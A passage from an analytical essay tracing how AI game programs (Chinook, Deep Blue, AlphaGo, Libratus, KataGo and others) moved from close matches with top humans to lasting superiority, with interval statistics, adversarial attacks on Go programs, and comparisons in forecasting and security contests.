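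The rematch, in Boston in August 1994, settled even less. Tinsley withdrew because of illness after six draws, and the title passed to Chinook. He was diagnosed with cancer the following week and died eight months later. Don Lafferty, the second-best human player, replaced Tinsley as challenger. University of Alberta's *1994 Man vs. Machine World Championship* records a 20-game match with one win each and 18 draws. Chinook kept the title because the holder retains it in a tie, and Brown (1994), in *Computer program beats human race at draughts*, announced "another weighty blow against humanity". The headline was premature, since Chinook had only drawn level over 26 games against the two best humans.

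Chinook won a longer match with Lafferty in January 1995 by one win to none, with 31 draws. That result alone is barely distinguishable from another tie. But Chinook never lost a game after 1994, and when the team retired it from human competition in 1997, its rating was about 200 points above the best human's, which corresponds to roughly three-quarters of the points in a match. *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), by Schaeffer's team, says that Chinook was much stronger than all human players by 1996. AI Impacts dates superhuman checkers to 1994 but warns that its data are somewhat unreliable. The 1996 date is easier to defend, because by then Chinook had a winning record as well as a title.

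Chinook became superior quickly after 1992, partly because its programmers had a dependable way to improve it. They worked backwards from the end of the game, computing the correct result of every position with few enough pieces. Chinook went into the London match with the results for all positions of up to seven pieces and 40 per cent of those with eight. It later had the complete eight-piece set, about 444 billion positions, and could not misjudge any of them. Its search looked many moves ahead, so even early in a game it often reached positions with a known result. Faster computers and larger databases were sure to make it stronger, whereas Tinsley, who had first won the world title in 1955, had little room left to improve.

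But the human standard that a program had to beat also fell when Tinsley died, because he had been far ahead of his nearest rival. *Checkers Is Solved* acknowledges that the unfinished match left open whether the Chinook of 1994 was better than Tinsley.

The same paper made further matches unnecessary by proving that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The proof took dozens of computers 18 years, according to Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*. A program that follows it cannot lose from the starting position. It also cannot beat an opponent who makes no mistakes, which helps explain why such strong players kept drawing. The proof does not show how to win most often against people who do make mistakes.

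Tinsley's narrow win in 1992 was a good signal of the program's lasting superiority, which came about four years later. It was a good signal mostly because people knew from outside the match that the program was improving by a method that could still make it much stronger.

### Chess

In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet four professors of artificial intelligence that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet comfortably, and no program beat him in a match until 1989, 21 years after he made it. Deep Thought, which graduate students at Carnegie Mellon had built around a custom chess chip, then beat him 4–0. In 1988 it had tied for first place in a strong Californian tournament, where it beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen. Kasparov, the world champion, beat it easily twice in October 1989, which showed how much stronger he was than an international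 master like Levy.

IBM hired the builders, and their next machine was Deep Blue. These were the main matches of the period:

| Date | Human | Program | Score (human first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | David Levy | Deep Thought | 0–4 |
| October 1989 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Thought | 2–0 |
| February 1996 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Blue | 4–2 |
| May 1997 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Blue | 2.5–3.5 |
| October 2002 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 4–4 |
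| January–February 2003 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Junior | 3–3 |
| November 2003 | Garry Kasparov | X3D Fritz | 2–2 |
| June 2005 | Michael Adams | Hydra | 0.5–5.5 |
| November–December 2006 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 2–4 |

In 1996 Deep Blue stunned Kasparov by winning the first game, but he won three of the next five and drew the other two. *Newsweek* put the rematch in New York on its cover as "The Brain's Last Stand". Kasparov won the first game, then resigned the second in a position that analysts soon found he might have drawn. By most accounts he never regained his composure. He drew the next three games, then fell into a known opening trap in the last and lost in 19 moves.

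Much of the public thought the match had settled the question, but specialists were more cautious. It was an exhibition of six games, whereas world championship matches had lasted between 16 and 48. General agreement that programs were better than any human came only around 2006. That year, according to AI Impacts, the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902 on a Swedish list of chess computers, above Kasparov's record of 2851, and Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, the reigning world champion.

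Part of the nine-year delay came from a lack of evidence. IBM retired Deep Blue after the match and declined a rematch, so nobody could add to the six games. Anyone who wanted to know whether computers had overtaken people had to wait for other programs to improve, and those were still weaker than Deep Blue.

Deep Blue used 480 special chess chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. Deep Fritz and Deep Junior, which ran on ordinary processors, examined about three million in 2002 and 2003. Deep Blue was therefore nearly 70 times faster, or about six doublings of speed. If each doubling is worth 50 rating points, as it was for Komodo at long time limits, a rough estimate of the lead Deep Blue's hardware gave it is 300 points. Ordinary programs usually gained fifty points a year, so they would have needed six years from 1997 to make that up. Kasparov was drawing with them in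 2003.

The rating lists give a similar result. If we start from Rybka's 2902 and subtract fifty points for each earlier year, the best ordinary program of 1997 would have been rated about 2450, some 400 points below Kasparov. Both calculations are imprecise. Programs differ in what they do with each position, Komodo belongs to a later generation, and the Swedish list rates computers mainly on games against each other, so its ratings are not strictly comparable with human ones. But both suggest that Deep Blue was several years ahead of the general trend, and that most of the delay was the time ordinary programs took to catch up.

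Preparation also mattered. IBM's team included grandmasters, who could study hundreds of Kasparov's published games and adjust the program between rounds, while Kasparov had almost no recent Deep Blue games to study. Preparation was less one-sided in later matches. Kramnik received a copy of Deep Fritz well before their 2002 match in Bahrain and used what he learned to steer towards quiet positions with the queens off the board. He led 3–1 after four games, then lost the fifth through a simple blunder and the sixth through an ambitious sacrifice. In November 2003 Kasparov won a game against X3D Fritz by locking the pawns together, which left the program shuffling its pieces without a plan. These programs were a threat to any player, but a well-prepared champion could still exploit their weaknesses.

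By 2006 preparation was no longer enough. Kramnik again had the program in advance, and during the games he could see the moves in its opening library for as long as it was playing from them. He lost two games and drew four. One loss came from a rare blunder, when he overlooked a checkmate in one move in a position that was otherwise about level. Without it the score might have been 3.5–2.5, the same as Deep Blue's in 1997.

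Taken on its own, the 2006 match deserved almost as much caution as the 1997 one, but by then there was more evidence. In 2005 Hydra, another machine with special hardware, had heavily beaten Michael Adams, who was ranked seventh in the world. The two machines scored 9.5 out of 12 across 2005 and 2006, which corresponds to a lead of about 230 rating points and is hard to put down to chance. The rate of progress was also well known. A program that was level with the champions in late 2003 and gained fifty points a year would have been 150 points ahead three years later and should have scored about 70 per cent, close to the 67 per cent that Deep Fritz scored.

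Deep Blue's 1997 win was an early signal of where chess was heading, but nobody could test the machine again, and ordinary programs took years to match it. Had IBM kept Deep Blue playing and improving at the usual rate, starting from equality with Kasparov, it would have been 200 rating points ahead by 2001, and the argument might have ended five years sooner. The drawn matches of 2002 and 2003 attracted far less attention but were a better signal, because the programs ran on ordinary computers, had faced opponents who had studied them, and were still improving at a known rate. From 2007, organisers increasingly gave grandmasters a head start against the best programs, such as an extra pawn, to keep the games competitive.

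## Go, poker and video games: close results soon followed by machine wins

In October 2015 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played ten games against Fan Hui, the European champion. It won all five formal games, but only three of the five informal ones, which gave the players much less time to think. Fifteen months later it won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals. By 2019 programs had also beaten strong professionals at no-limit poker and at two video games, Dota 2 and StarCraft II. These wins came much faster than those in chess and backgammon, but not all of them established lasting superiority.

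### Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, trying to enclose territory and capture opposing stones by surrounding them. Grace estimates that programs were better than beginners by 1987, and they needed about thirty more years to reach the top level of play. AlphaGo made the last part of that progress in less than two years. The final column of the table shows which long-run winning rates are compatible with each score, at 95 per cent confidence.

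| Date | Opponent | Score for the program | Compatible winning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Fan Hui, formal games | 5–0 | 48–100% |
| October 2015 | Fan Hui, informal games | 3–2 | 15–95% |
| March 2016 | Lee Sedol | 4–1 | 28–99% |
| December 2016–January 2017 | Professionals online | 60–0 | 94–100% |
| May 2017 | Ke Jie | 3–0 | 29–100% |
| October 2017 | The May 2017 version, against its successor | 89–11 | 81–94% |

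Fan Hui held the second of nine professional ranks, well below the strongest players in Asia. Lee Sedol, a Korean with 18 international titles, predicted after the October games that he would beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1. He may have been right about the version that had played Fan Hui, but DeepMind rated the version that played in Seoul in March about 600 Elo points higher. Ratings based largely on games between programs tend to overstate progress against people, but even half that gain would have made a five-month-old assessment useless. At 600 points in five months, the 180-point margin of error on a ten-game match shifts the estimated crossover date by only about six weeks.

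AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1. Its 37th move in the second game became famous because, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts, it went against centuries of accepted wisdom about Go. Lee won the fourth game with an unexpected move in the centre, and AlphaGo answered it with a run of poor moves. Taken alone, the match proved little more than Deep Blue's win over Kasparov did, since a program that would win only 28 per cent of a long series could have produced the same score. But DeepMind, unlike IBM, kept improving its program and kept it playing.

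The 60 online games were much stronger evidence. AlphaGo played them under a pseudonym against dozens of professionals, including Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. A winning rate of at least 94 per cent corresponds to a lead of at least about 480 rating points. Most of the games allowed only 20 or 30 seconds a move, which favours a computer, but in May Ke Jie had three hours per game and still lost all three games. He lost the first by half a point, the smallest possible margin. The final score against a program like AlphaGo is a poor guide to the gap in strength, because the program chooses moves to maximise its chance of winning, whatever the margin, and will give up points to make a win safer.

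DeepMind retired AlphaGo after it beat Ke Jie, but this time the retirement did not leave the question open. DeepMind had published its methods, and the 2017 version ran on a single machine, so other groups soon built their own programs. Wang and colleagues report that ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. KataGo, a free program by David Wu, then beat ELF OpenGo after training equivalent to 513 days on one graphics processor. Within about three years of the match with Lee, anyone could download a program that would beat the world's best players in normal play.

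### Poker

Poker adds hidden cards and a lot of luck. In *heads-up* (two-player) Texas hold'em, the *limit* game fixes the size of every bet, while *no-limit* players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Researchers state results in thousandths of a big blind, a compulsory opening bet, per hand. A professional typically hopes to win 50 of these units per hand from a weaker opponent, according to *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017).

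| Match | Game | Hands | Winner | Margin, with approximate error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris, 2007 | Limit | 3,990 | Humans | 10 ± 60 |
| Polaris, 2008 | Limit | 6,000 | Program | 33 ± 50 |
| Claudico, 2015 | No-limit | 80,000 | Humans | 92 ± 100 |
| Libratus, 2017 | No-limit | 120,000 | Program | 147 ± 80 |

All four matches used duplicate deals, in which two humans played opposite sides of the same cards. The error estimates for Polaris are rough figures scaled from much longer duplicate matches that Bowling and colleagues ran between programs. Those for the other two matches come from the published significance levels.

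Polaris, like Chinook, came from the University of Alberta. In July 2007 it played four sessions in Vancouver against the professionals Phil Laak and Ali Eslami. Laak won $2,670 and Eslami lost $2,275, so luck with the cards accounted for most of each result, and together they finished $395 ahead. The university's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship* reports no statistically significant difference in skill, and adds that Polaris may have made the better decisions overall. The press was less cautious. Card Player's *Humans Still Masters of Computer Poker* said computers would have to wait to take over the game, and Prospect's *Polaris out-bluffed* (2007) cheerfully reported that humanity remained ahead, if only by a slim margin.

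An improved Polaris returned a year later to play six matches against a team from a poker coaching site. It won three, lost two and drew one, with any match counted as a draw if the totals differed by less than $25,000. The third match shows why duplicate deals are useful. One human won $251,500 while his teammate, holding the opposite cards, lost $307,500 (Harris, 2008, *Polaris 2.0 Defeats Stoxpoker Team in Man-Machine Poker Championship Rematch*). Polaris therefore won the match by $56,000, although the first player's result alone would have suggested that it had lost badly.

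Michael Bowling, who led the Alberta team, called the victory a "crossing point" at which programs could be considered equal to the best humans (Ho, *U of A computer wins poker competition*). The score couldn't establish that, because a lead of 33 with an error of 50 is also consistent with a program slightly weaker than its opponents. But later evidence supports Bowling's judgement. In 2015 his group published Cepheus, a nearly perfect strategy for the limit game, and then had it play two million hands against the 2008 version of Polaris, which lost by only 22 units, less than half of what a professional hopes to win from a weaker player.

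Cepheus also settled the contest between humans and machines in limit poker. Even an opponent who knew its strategy completely and played without mistakes for 70 years, at 200 hands an hour and 12 hours a day, would have about one chance in twenty of finishing behind. The 2007 tie therefore came seven and a half years before proof of lasting machine superiority, which makes it an early signal by the five-year standard. However, programs had probably overtaken people before that proof. A 2011 program from the same group lost to Cepheus by only 8 units.

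No-limit poker has vastly more possible situations. Claudico, from Carnegie Mellon University, played four leading specialists at a Pittsburgh casino in April and May 2015. The humans won by 732,713 chips, and the organisers called the result a statistical tie because it was not significant at the usual 95 per cent level. But in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, Ganzfried (2015), one of Claudico's creators, called it a relatively decisive win for the humans and noted that it was significant at the 90 per cent level.

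Ganzfried's description is better than "tie." The data fit anything from a very slight lead for Claudico to a human lead of about 190 units, so a tie is near one end of the range. The best single estimate, 92, is nearly twice a professional's target. Top humans have beaten each other by more. Ganzfried cites two challenge matches with margins of 139 and 247, but each lasted only 15,000 hands, so those margins are even less certain than Claudico's.

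Individual hands also exposed a flaw in Claudico. The program had stored responses to a limited set of bet sizes and rounded other bets to one of these, so its figure for the pot could be wrong. In one hand it had put in close to 10,000 of its 20,000 chips but played as if it had put in about 7,000, and it folded when the odds favoured continuing. Communications of the ACM reports that the team scrapped Claudico and started again.

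The replacement, Libratus, calculated a fresh response to the exact bet it faced. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm tested this method on a small version of the game, where it cut the loss to the most damaging possible opponent from 1,465 units to 119. Libratus also improved during its 20-day match in January 2017. Each night it worked out responses to bet sizes that its opponents had used often and its stored strategy handled poorly, so a weakness the professionals found one day could be fixed by the next.

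Libratus won by 147 units. Two equal sides would produce a lead that large about twice in ten thousand matches, and even the bottom of the error range, about 70, is a good professional margin. Libratus also finished ahead of each of its four opponents, two of whom had played Claudico. Claudico was probably well behind the humans in 2015, and a different program closed the gap. Someone who read the 2015 result as a tie and expected a machine victory soon would have been right about the timing, but probably wrong about how close Claudico was.

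### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy the other's base. OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, lost two games to professional teams at the game's world championship in August 2018, after having a good chance of winning for at least the first 20 minutes of each. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0.

Two wins are compatible with a true winning rate as low as 16 per cent. Better evidence came a few days later, when OpenAI let the public play against the program and it won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games. Most opponents were far from world class, however, and 29 teams beat it. OpenAI also reported that the April version won 99.9 per cent of its games against the version that had lost in Vancouver, which would correspond to a gain of about 1,200 rating points in eight months.

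These matches used a reduced version of Dota 2. Teams chose from 17 heroes, while the full game had more than a hundred, and the rules excluded some items and abilities. Much of a professional's skill lies in knowing how all those heroes interact. OpenAI Five had probably passed the best humans at the reduced game by April 2019, but it never played them at the full game.

StarCraft II players build an economy and an army in real time and see only the parts of the map near their own units. In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar won ten private games, five against Dario Wünsch (TLO) and five against Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa). In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) puts MaNa at about 13th in the 2018 championship standings and concludes that AlphaStar had reached a broadly high professional level, though it was not necessarily the stronger player.

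The conditions justify that caution. TLO did not play his usual faction. The humans faced a different version of AlphaStar in each game, so they could not exploit a weakness they had seen in the previous game. AlphaStar could also issue short bursts of commands faster and more precisely than a person can, and Korzekwa notes that it compares less favourably with people if the task excludes such speed. It lost the live game under the new camera rule, in which MaNa kept landing a few units behind its base and AlphaStar kept marching its army back and forth in response. That version had trained for only about a week, so its inexperience may explain the loss as well as the camera rule does.

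DeepMind then trained AlphaStar to play with a camera and tighter limits on its commands, and entered it anonymously in the public online rankings. By October 2019 it had reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three factions, and ranked above 99.8 per cent of rated players. But the strongest professionals are also in the top 0.2 per cent, and they can be far better than an ordinary Grandmaster. DeepMind ended the project without a long formal series against them under the new rules, so nobody established whether AlphaStar had overtaken them.

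### Why progress was fast and sometimes stopped

All these programs learned at least partly by *self-play*, practising against copies of themselves as TD-Gammon had. The opponent improves along with the program, so the program doesn't need a human teacher at each level. AlphaGo started from records of human games, but AlphaGo Zero, the successor that won 89–11, started from random moves and trained for 40 days.

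Later developers could give their programs far more practice than was possible in the early 1990s, when TD-Gammon improved much more slowly. TD-Gammon played at most 1.5 million games, while AlphaGo Zero played about 29 million with a far larger network. OpenAI Five accumulated the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota 2 in ten months, and the team used about eight times as much computing to train the version that beat OG as it had for the version that lost in Vancouver. Libratus used more than 15 million processor-hours, compared with two or three million for Claudico.

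The developers were also still improving their programs when the close results came in. Claudico's team learned from its defeat which faults to fix, and OpenAI had a better-trained version ready within eight months. When a well-funded team is about to use a near-parity result to improve its program, that result is a much stronger sign that the program will overtake humans.

Self-play also depends on a quick, automatic way to decide who won. A computer can score a game of Go in an instant and start another. Persuasion has no such scoring rule, so developers cannot assume that extra computing will improve a persuader as quickly.

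In some games, developers stopped for practical reasons before their programs had clearly overtaken the best humans. A company gains little from years of further matches after a famous victory, and training is expensive. This mattered less in Go, because volunteers and other companies continued the work, but OpenAI Five and AlphaStar had no comparable successors. Video games also change through regular updates, so a program that stops training can fall behind even if its human opponents don't improve.

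### Strong on average, weak in the worst case

Even a long run of wins shows only how a program does against the opponents it has faced. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that match results usually don't measure how a program would do against the worst possible opponent. The 2008 poker program Polaris lost 22 units per hand to nearly perfect play, but Bowling and colleagues calculated that an opponent designed specifically to beat it could win 235.

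The two measures can move in opposite directions. The 2009 version of Hyperborean, another Alberta program, did slightly better against Cepheus than the 2008 version, losing 19 units instead of 22.5, but its loss to a worst-case opponent rose from 267 to 441.

Researchers can't calculate the worst case exactly in Go, but they can look for bad cases by training an attacker. Wang and colleagues trained one by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could find out how KataGo's network judged any position but could not inspect its internal settings. The first successful attack won on a technicality, by inducing KataGo, which was playing without looking ahead, to pass too early and lose under the scoring rules. A simple restriction on passing stopped this attack completely, so the team trained another attacker.

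The second attack was more serious. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. Once the ring has no empty points next to it, the attacker captures it and wins. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning often stays above 99 per cent until one move before the capture. Training this attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

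KataGo loses to the attacker less often when it searches further ahead, but it still loses most games. It lost 97 per cent when it examined about 4,000 positions a move, a setting at which it is already much stronger than the best humans. It lost 82 per cent with a million positions and 72 per cent with ten million, which can take more than an hour a move on a powerful home computer. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs, who don't fall for the trick. KataGo beats professionals, professionals would easily beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo, so the three can't be ranked on a single scale.

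Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the research team, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. Playing unaided, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would normally make a professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other people used the method against several leading programs, including ELF OpenGo and Tencent's FineArt.

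*Go has been un-solved*, a forum post, concluded that strong humans can still beat the strongest Go programs. This is right in that the programs lack lasting superiority, but a person who plays ordinary Go against KataGo has almost no chance. As far as Wang and colleagues know, professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for about three years without anyone exploiting the flaw. Ordinary play is evidently a poor way to find such weaknesses, even when thousands of experts take part.

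Which kind of superiority matters depends on the use. A fraudster's chatbot can do great harm if it persuades most of the people it contacts, even if a few know a reliable way to defeat it. A program that protects a bank from fraud can fail even if it stops most attacks, because criminals will keep looking for one that works and then share it.

Repairing KataGo has proved difficult. From December 2022 its developer started a small fraction of its practice games, at first 0.08 per cent, with the attack already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the repaired program, it used a slightly different ring to win 47 per cent of games in which KataGo searched about 4,000 positions a move. A newer attacker won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at that setting, and 27 per cent when KataGo searched sixteen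 times as many positions, according to *Beyond the Board*.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tested two more ambitious defences. In the first, the researchers alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker with less than 5 per cent as much training won 81 per cent of games when the defender searched 512 positions a move. The defence had some effect, since the same attacker won only 4 per cent of games when the defender searched 4,096 positions. The final attacker from the nine rounds did better against deep search, winning 42 per cent of games even when the defender searched about 65,000 positions.

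The other defence used a different kind of network. KataGo's developer suggested in a comment on *Go has been un-solved* that its network had learned to judge whether stones were safe by passing information between neighbouring points, a shortcut that works in more than 99.9 per cent of cases but fails on large rings. KataGo's kind of network is especially suited to combining local information in this way. To test the theory, the researchers trained a Go program built on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached roughly the level of top humans but lost 78 per cent of its games to an attacker adapted to it, which again used rings.

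That result makes the network design an unlikely explanation. The researchers now suspect self-play, because a program that practises only against copies of itself may never meet an opponent who builds such rings, and so never learn to judge them. If so, the method that took Go programs past human players so quickly also left them with this weakness. The researchers suggest training against a much wider variety of attackers, or letting a program adapt while someone is trying to exploit it. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (December 2025) still listed the attacks on KataGo among the known imperfections of superhuman programs.

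## How long crossing the human range has taken, measured across many tasks

Go programs took more than thirty years to get from beginner level to the top, but only about a year and a half to get from a close contest with a professional to beating every professional in normal play. People who argue about how soon AI will overtake humans at a new task often quote the time from beginner level to the top, although after a near-parity result, the relevant figure is the time from a close contest to consistent wins.

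AI Impacts has studied how long AI takes to cross the human range most systematically. For each task, its researchers looked for the year a program first matched a human beginner and the year one first matched or passed the best human performance they could find. AI Impacts puts the time between them at about 49 years for chess (1957 to 2006) and about 38 for checkers (1956 to 1994). Grace gives more than 30 years for Go (before 1987 to 2017), and Korzekwa about 21 for StarCraft (1998 to 2018). AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) gives only three years for classifying photographs (2012 to 2015).

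The starting dates are poorly supported. For chess, AI Impacts relied on an unsourced chart that puts a program's rating at about 800 in 1957. Another unsourced chart has a machine above 1000 around 1950, and AI Impacts chose the later date to err towards a short crossing. The early Go ratings are informed guesses, because programs rarely played in tournaments then. For checkers, part of the evidence of beginner-level play in 1956 is that IBM's share price reportedly rose after shareholders saw the program. Still, an error of five years hardly matters in a total of forty. The problem with the StarCraft figure is its endpoint, which is a high professional level rather than superiority over the best players.

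The three years for photographs run from 2012, when a program reached an error rate of 15.3 per cent on images from the ImageNet collection, to 2015, when another reached 4.5 per cent. Each program could name five categories for an image and got credit if one was right. AI Impacts had five people try the task with no time limit and used their median error rate, 19 per cent, as the beginner level. For the top level it used the 5.1 per cent error rate of one trained annotator on 1,500 images. That score has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points, so the 2015 result was a tie with one person. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the same 5.1 per cent as average human performance and requires half that error rate for superhuman performance, which moves the end date to 2017.

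Even so, image classifiers crossed the human range quickly, mainly because untrained people are already good at recognising things in photographs. The human range in chess is very wide. By the Elo formula, a beginner rated 800 would score about six points in a million games against a champion rated 2882. Programs could play chess at beginner level as soon as they could play a complete game, whereas image classifiers needed at least 14 years to reach the untrained human level. Measured from the first attempt to the top human level, chess and Go took 49 years each, checkers took 43 and images took at least 17. The slowest of these tasks therefore took at most about three times as long as the fastest, compared with sixteen times as long when measured from beginner level.

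*The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace 2015) uses the long crossings as evidence about general AI. If narrow skills each take decades to pass from the worst human level to the best, a system that combines many of them will probably not cross that range quickly. Grace also gives a reason it might. Chess programs gain only 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware, but a rough calculation from the weak correlation between brain size and intelligence suggests that a brain twice as large would play chess about 300 points better. At those rates, crossing the whole chess range would take 35 to 70 doublings for a chess program and about seven for something that scales as brains do. Grace acknowledges that every step of the brain calculation is shaky, but it does show that the 49 years may be specific to one kind of program.

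### From a close result to lasting superiority

A program that plays a close match with the champion has already crossed nearly all of the human range. In chess, 40 of the 49 years the crossing took had passed when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. How long the program then takes to build a clear lead depends on how fast it improves near the top.

The rate of improvement doesn't seem to change much when programs reach the champion's level. Chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year between 1957 and 2006. After they had passed every human player, they gained about 47 a year, based on the best program's rating of 3558 in July 2020. If lasting superiority requires a lead of about 200 points, enough to score 76 per cent against the champion, a program needs four or five years to reach it after drawing level. Progress in image classification did slow after 2015, but it is measured by error rate,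 which can't fall below zero.

The game cases give these intervals:

| Game | First near-parity result | First win | Lasting superiority | Years from near parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 1993 | 1979 | About 1998 | 5 |
| Checkers | 1990 | 1995 | 1996 | 6 |
| Chess | 1997 | 1997 | About 2006 | 9 |
| Limit poker, two players | 2007 | 2008 | 2015 at the latest | Up to 7½ |
| No-limit poker, two players | 2015 | 2017 | 2017 | Under 2 |
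| Go | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 in normal play; unfinished against deliberate attacks | About 1½ |
| Dota 2, reduced version | 2018 | 2019 | Unfinished | – |
| StarCraft II | 2018–19 | 2018, in private | Unfinished | – |

Several entries depend on a judgement about when the interval starts or ends. The checkers interval starts with an exhibition in December 1990 in which, according to Schaeffer's *Checkers*, Tinsley beat Chinook once and drew every other game. If it started with their 1992 championship match, it would be four years. Backgammon would take 19 years if it started with BKG's lucky win in 1979, and limit poker would take about four if the strong 2011 program counted as the end. The choice matters less for chess. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge starts the superhuman period in 2005 instead of 2006, and no person has won a match against a chess program since.

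The finished intervals range from one and a half to nine years, with a median of five and a half. Someone who knew only that a program had just played a close contest with a top player could reasonably expect clear superiority within a decade, but would have little basis for predicting whether it would take two years or eight. In three of the eight games, programs reached lasting superiority within five years. Even if these games were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true frequency anywhere from 9 to 76 per cent.

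The four contests that began before 2010 took five years or more, while Go and no-limit poker took less than two. Two years may not be typical of recent AI, though, because both unfinished cases are also recent, and the fast ones had self-play, heavy spending and developers who wanted to cross the whole range. With so few cases, nobody can say how much each of these factors contributed.

The tasks studied aren't a random sample. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* lists studies of four games (chess, Go, checkers and StarCraft) and one medical task, the diagnosis of diabetic eye disease. Researchers who want to measure a crossing have to choose tasks where AI has crossed the human range, or nearly crossed it. A skill at which programs came close to people and then stalled for twenty years would have no end date and would probably not be on the list. Leaving out such cases makes AI's eventual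 superiority look more certain than it is.

A second bias makes the crossing look slower, because a program that jumps from far below the human range to far above it never plays a close match for people to remember. Calculating machines passed people at arithmetic without any dramatic period of near-parity, and Grace mentions arithmetic and some narrow perceptual tasks as quick crossings. For a forecast that starts from an observed tie, this bias matters less than the missing stalls, since a tie means that no such jump happened. The missing stalls matter most for tasks such as persuasion, where people dispute whether there is much room above the best humans at all.

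### Forecasting: the same comparison every season

Repeated comparisons on a fixed schedule avoid some of these problems, because nobody has to wait until a program looks ready for a famous opponent. Metaculus has compared bots with professional forecasters this way since 2024. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the round of January to April 2026, in which ten professionals, chosen for their record on the site, answered 99 questions that the bots also answered. The tournament covered subjects from elections to the price of petrol. Metaculus picked its team of ten bots by their scores on other questions, so a bot could not earn a place through lucky answers to the questions used in the comparison.

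When a yes-or-no question resolves as yes, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

Suppose the professionals give an event a 61 per cent chance, the bots give it 50 per cent, and it happens. The bots then score about −20, their average for the second quarter of 2025. They would score −0.26, their average for summer 2026, if they had given the event a 60.8 per cent chance.

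The 95 per cent interval for the professionals' lead was 11.4 to 28.6 points in the second quarter of 2025 and −2.4 to 4.9 in spring 2026. The bots gained about 19 points, with a margin of error of about 9, so chance is a very poor explanation. A single match could not have shown this gain. The bots gained another point by summer, but that was well within the error (Wilson gives a p-value of 0.784), and a real gain of several points could go unnoticed at this precision.

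Professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts. Bots answered during the last 90 minutes without seeing the professionals' forecasts, so they had less time but could use the latest news. These differences affect the size of the gap more than how much it shrank, provided the rules stayed much the same between rounds.

A tie between teams also doesn't show who the best individual forecaster is. In spring 2026, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot. By summer, only four did. Averaging several forecasts cancels some of their errors, and evidently the bots could match the professionals as a team before any single bot could match the best professionals.

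The Metaculus Cup, a contest open to everyone, shows how much the choice of bot matters. *AI forecasting in 2026* tracks Metaculus's own fairly simple bots. One of them finished 37th of 551 in summer 2025 and 23rd of 539 that fall, and another finished 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. Those ranks suggest modest progress at most. But *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a specialist company, Preseen, took third place in the same spring contest. De Neufville works with Preseen, and had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In late August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that AI systems finished first and second.

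That was a first win, but one tournament can't establish lasting superiority. Two separate series moving in the same direction are better evidence. In October 2025, the best model on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. The Brier score measures the squared error of a probability forecast, so lower is better. By July 2026 the institute judged that AI had probably reached parity.

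### Security competitions: ranks without a common scale

Hacking contests go back further, but their results are harder to compare over time. In August 2016 Mayhem, a program that had just won a US government competition for machines, entered the capture-the-flag final at DEF CON, a hackers' conference. Teams had to attack each other's software while defending their own. Mayhem finished last of 15, even though the final used a software format designed for the machines' competition.

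Recent AI agents have ranked much higher, though against different opponents. At two open contests in early 2025, the best AI teams finished in the top 5 per cent of about 400 teams at one and the top 10 per cent of about 8,000 at the other. Later that year, in a Stanford-led study, an agent called ARTEMIS and ten security professionals searched the same university network for weaknesses, and ARTEMIS ranked second.

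The results make it very likely that agents have improved a great deal since 2016, but the change from last of 15 to second of 11 doesn't give a rate of improvement or show how ARTEMIS would have ranked among the DEF CON finalists. Those finalists were among the best teams in the world, while many entrants in an open contest are students and hobbyists. Searching a network for weaknesses is also a different job from fighting off rivals in real time. A rank doesn't show the size of the gap either, so second place could be just behind first or barely ahead of third.

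### What forecasters expected

Experts have been predicting when these crossings would happen for as long as programs have played games. For chess, we can check the forecasts against two dates, 1997, when Deep Blue won, and about 2006, when programs became generally better than human players.

| Forecast | Made in | Predicted year | Against 1997 | Against 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, AI pioneers | 1958 | 1968 | 29 years early | 38 years early |
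| David Levy's trend line | 1986 | 1994 | 3 early | 12 early |
| Hans Berliner | 1989 | 1992 | 5 early | 14 early |
| Median of 43 experts and strong players | 1989 | About 2000 | 3 late | 6 early |
| Mean of the same group | 1989 | 2005 | 8 late | 1 early |
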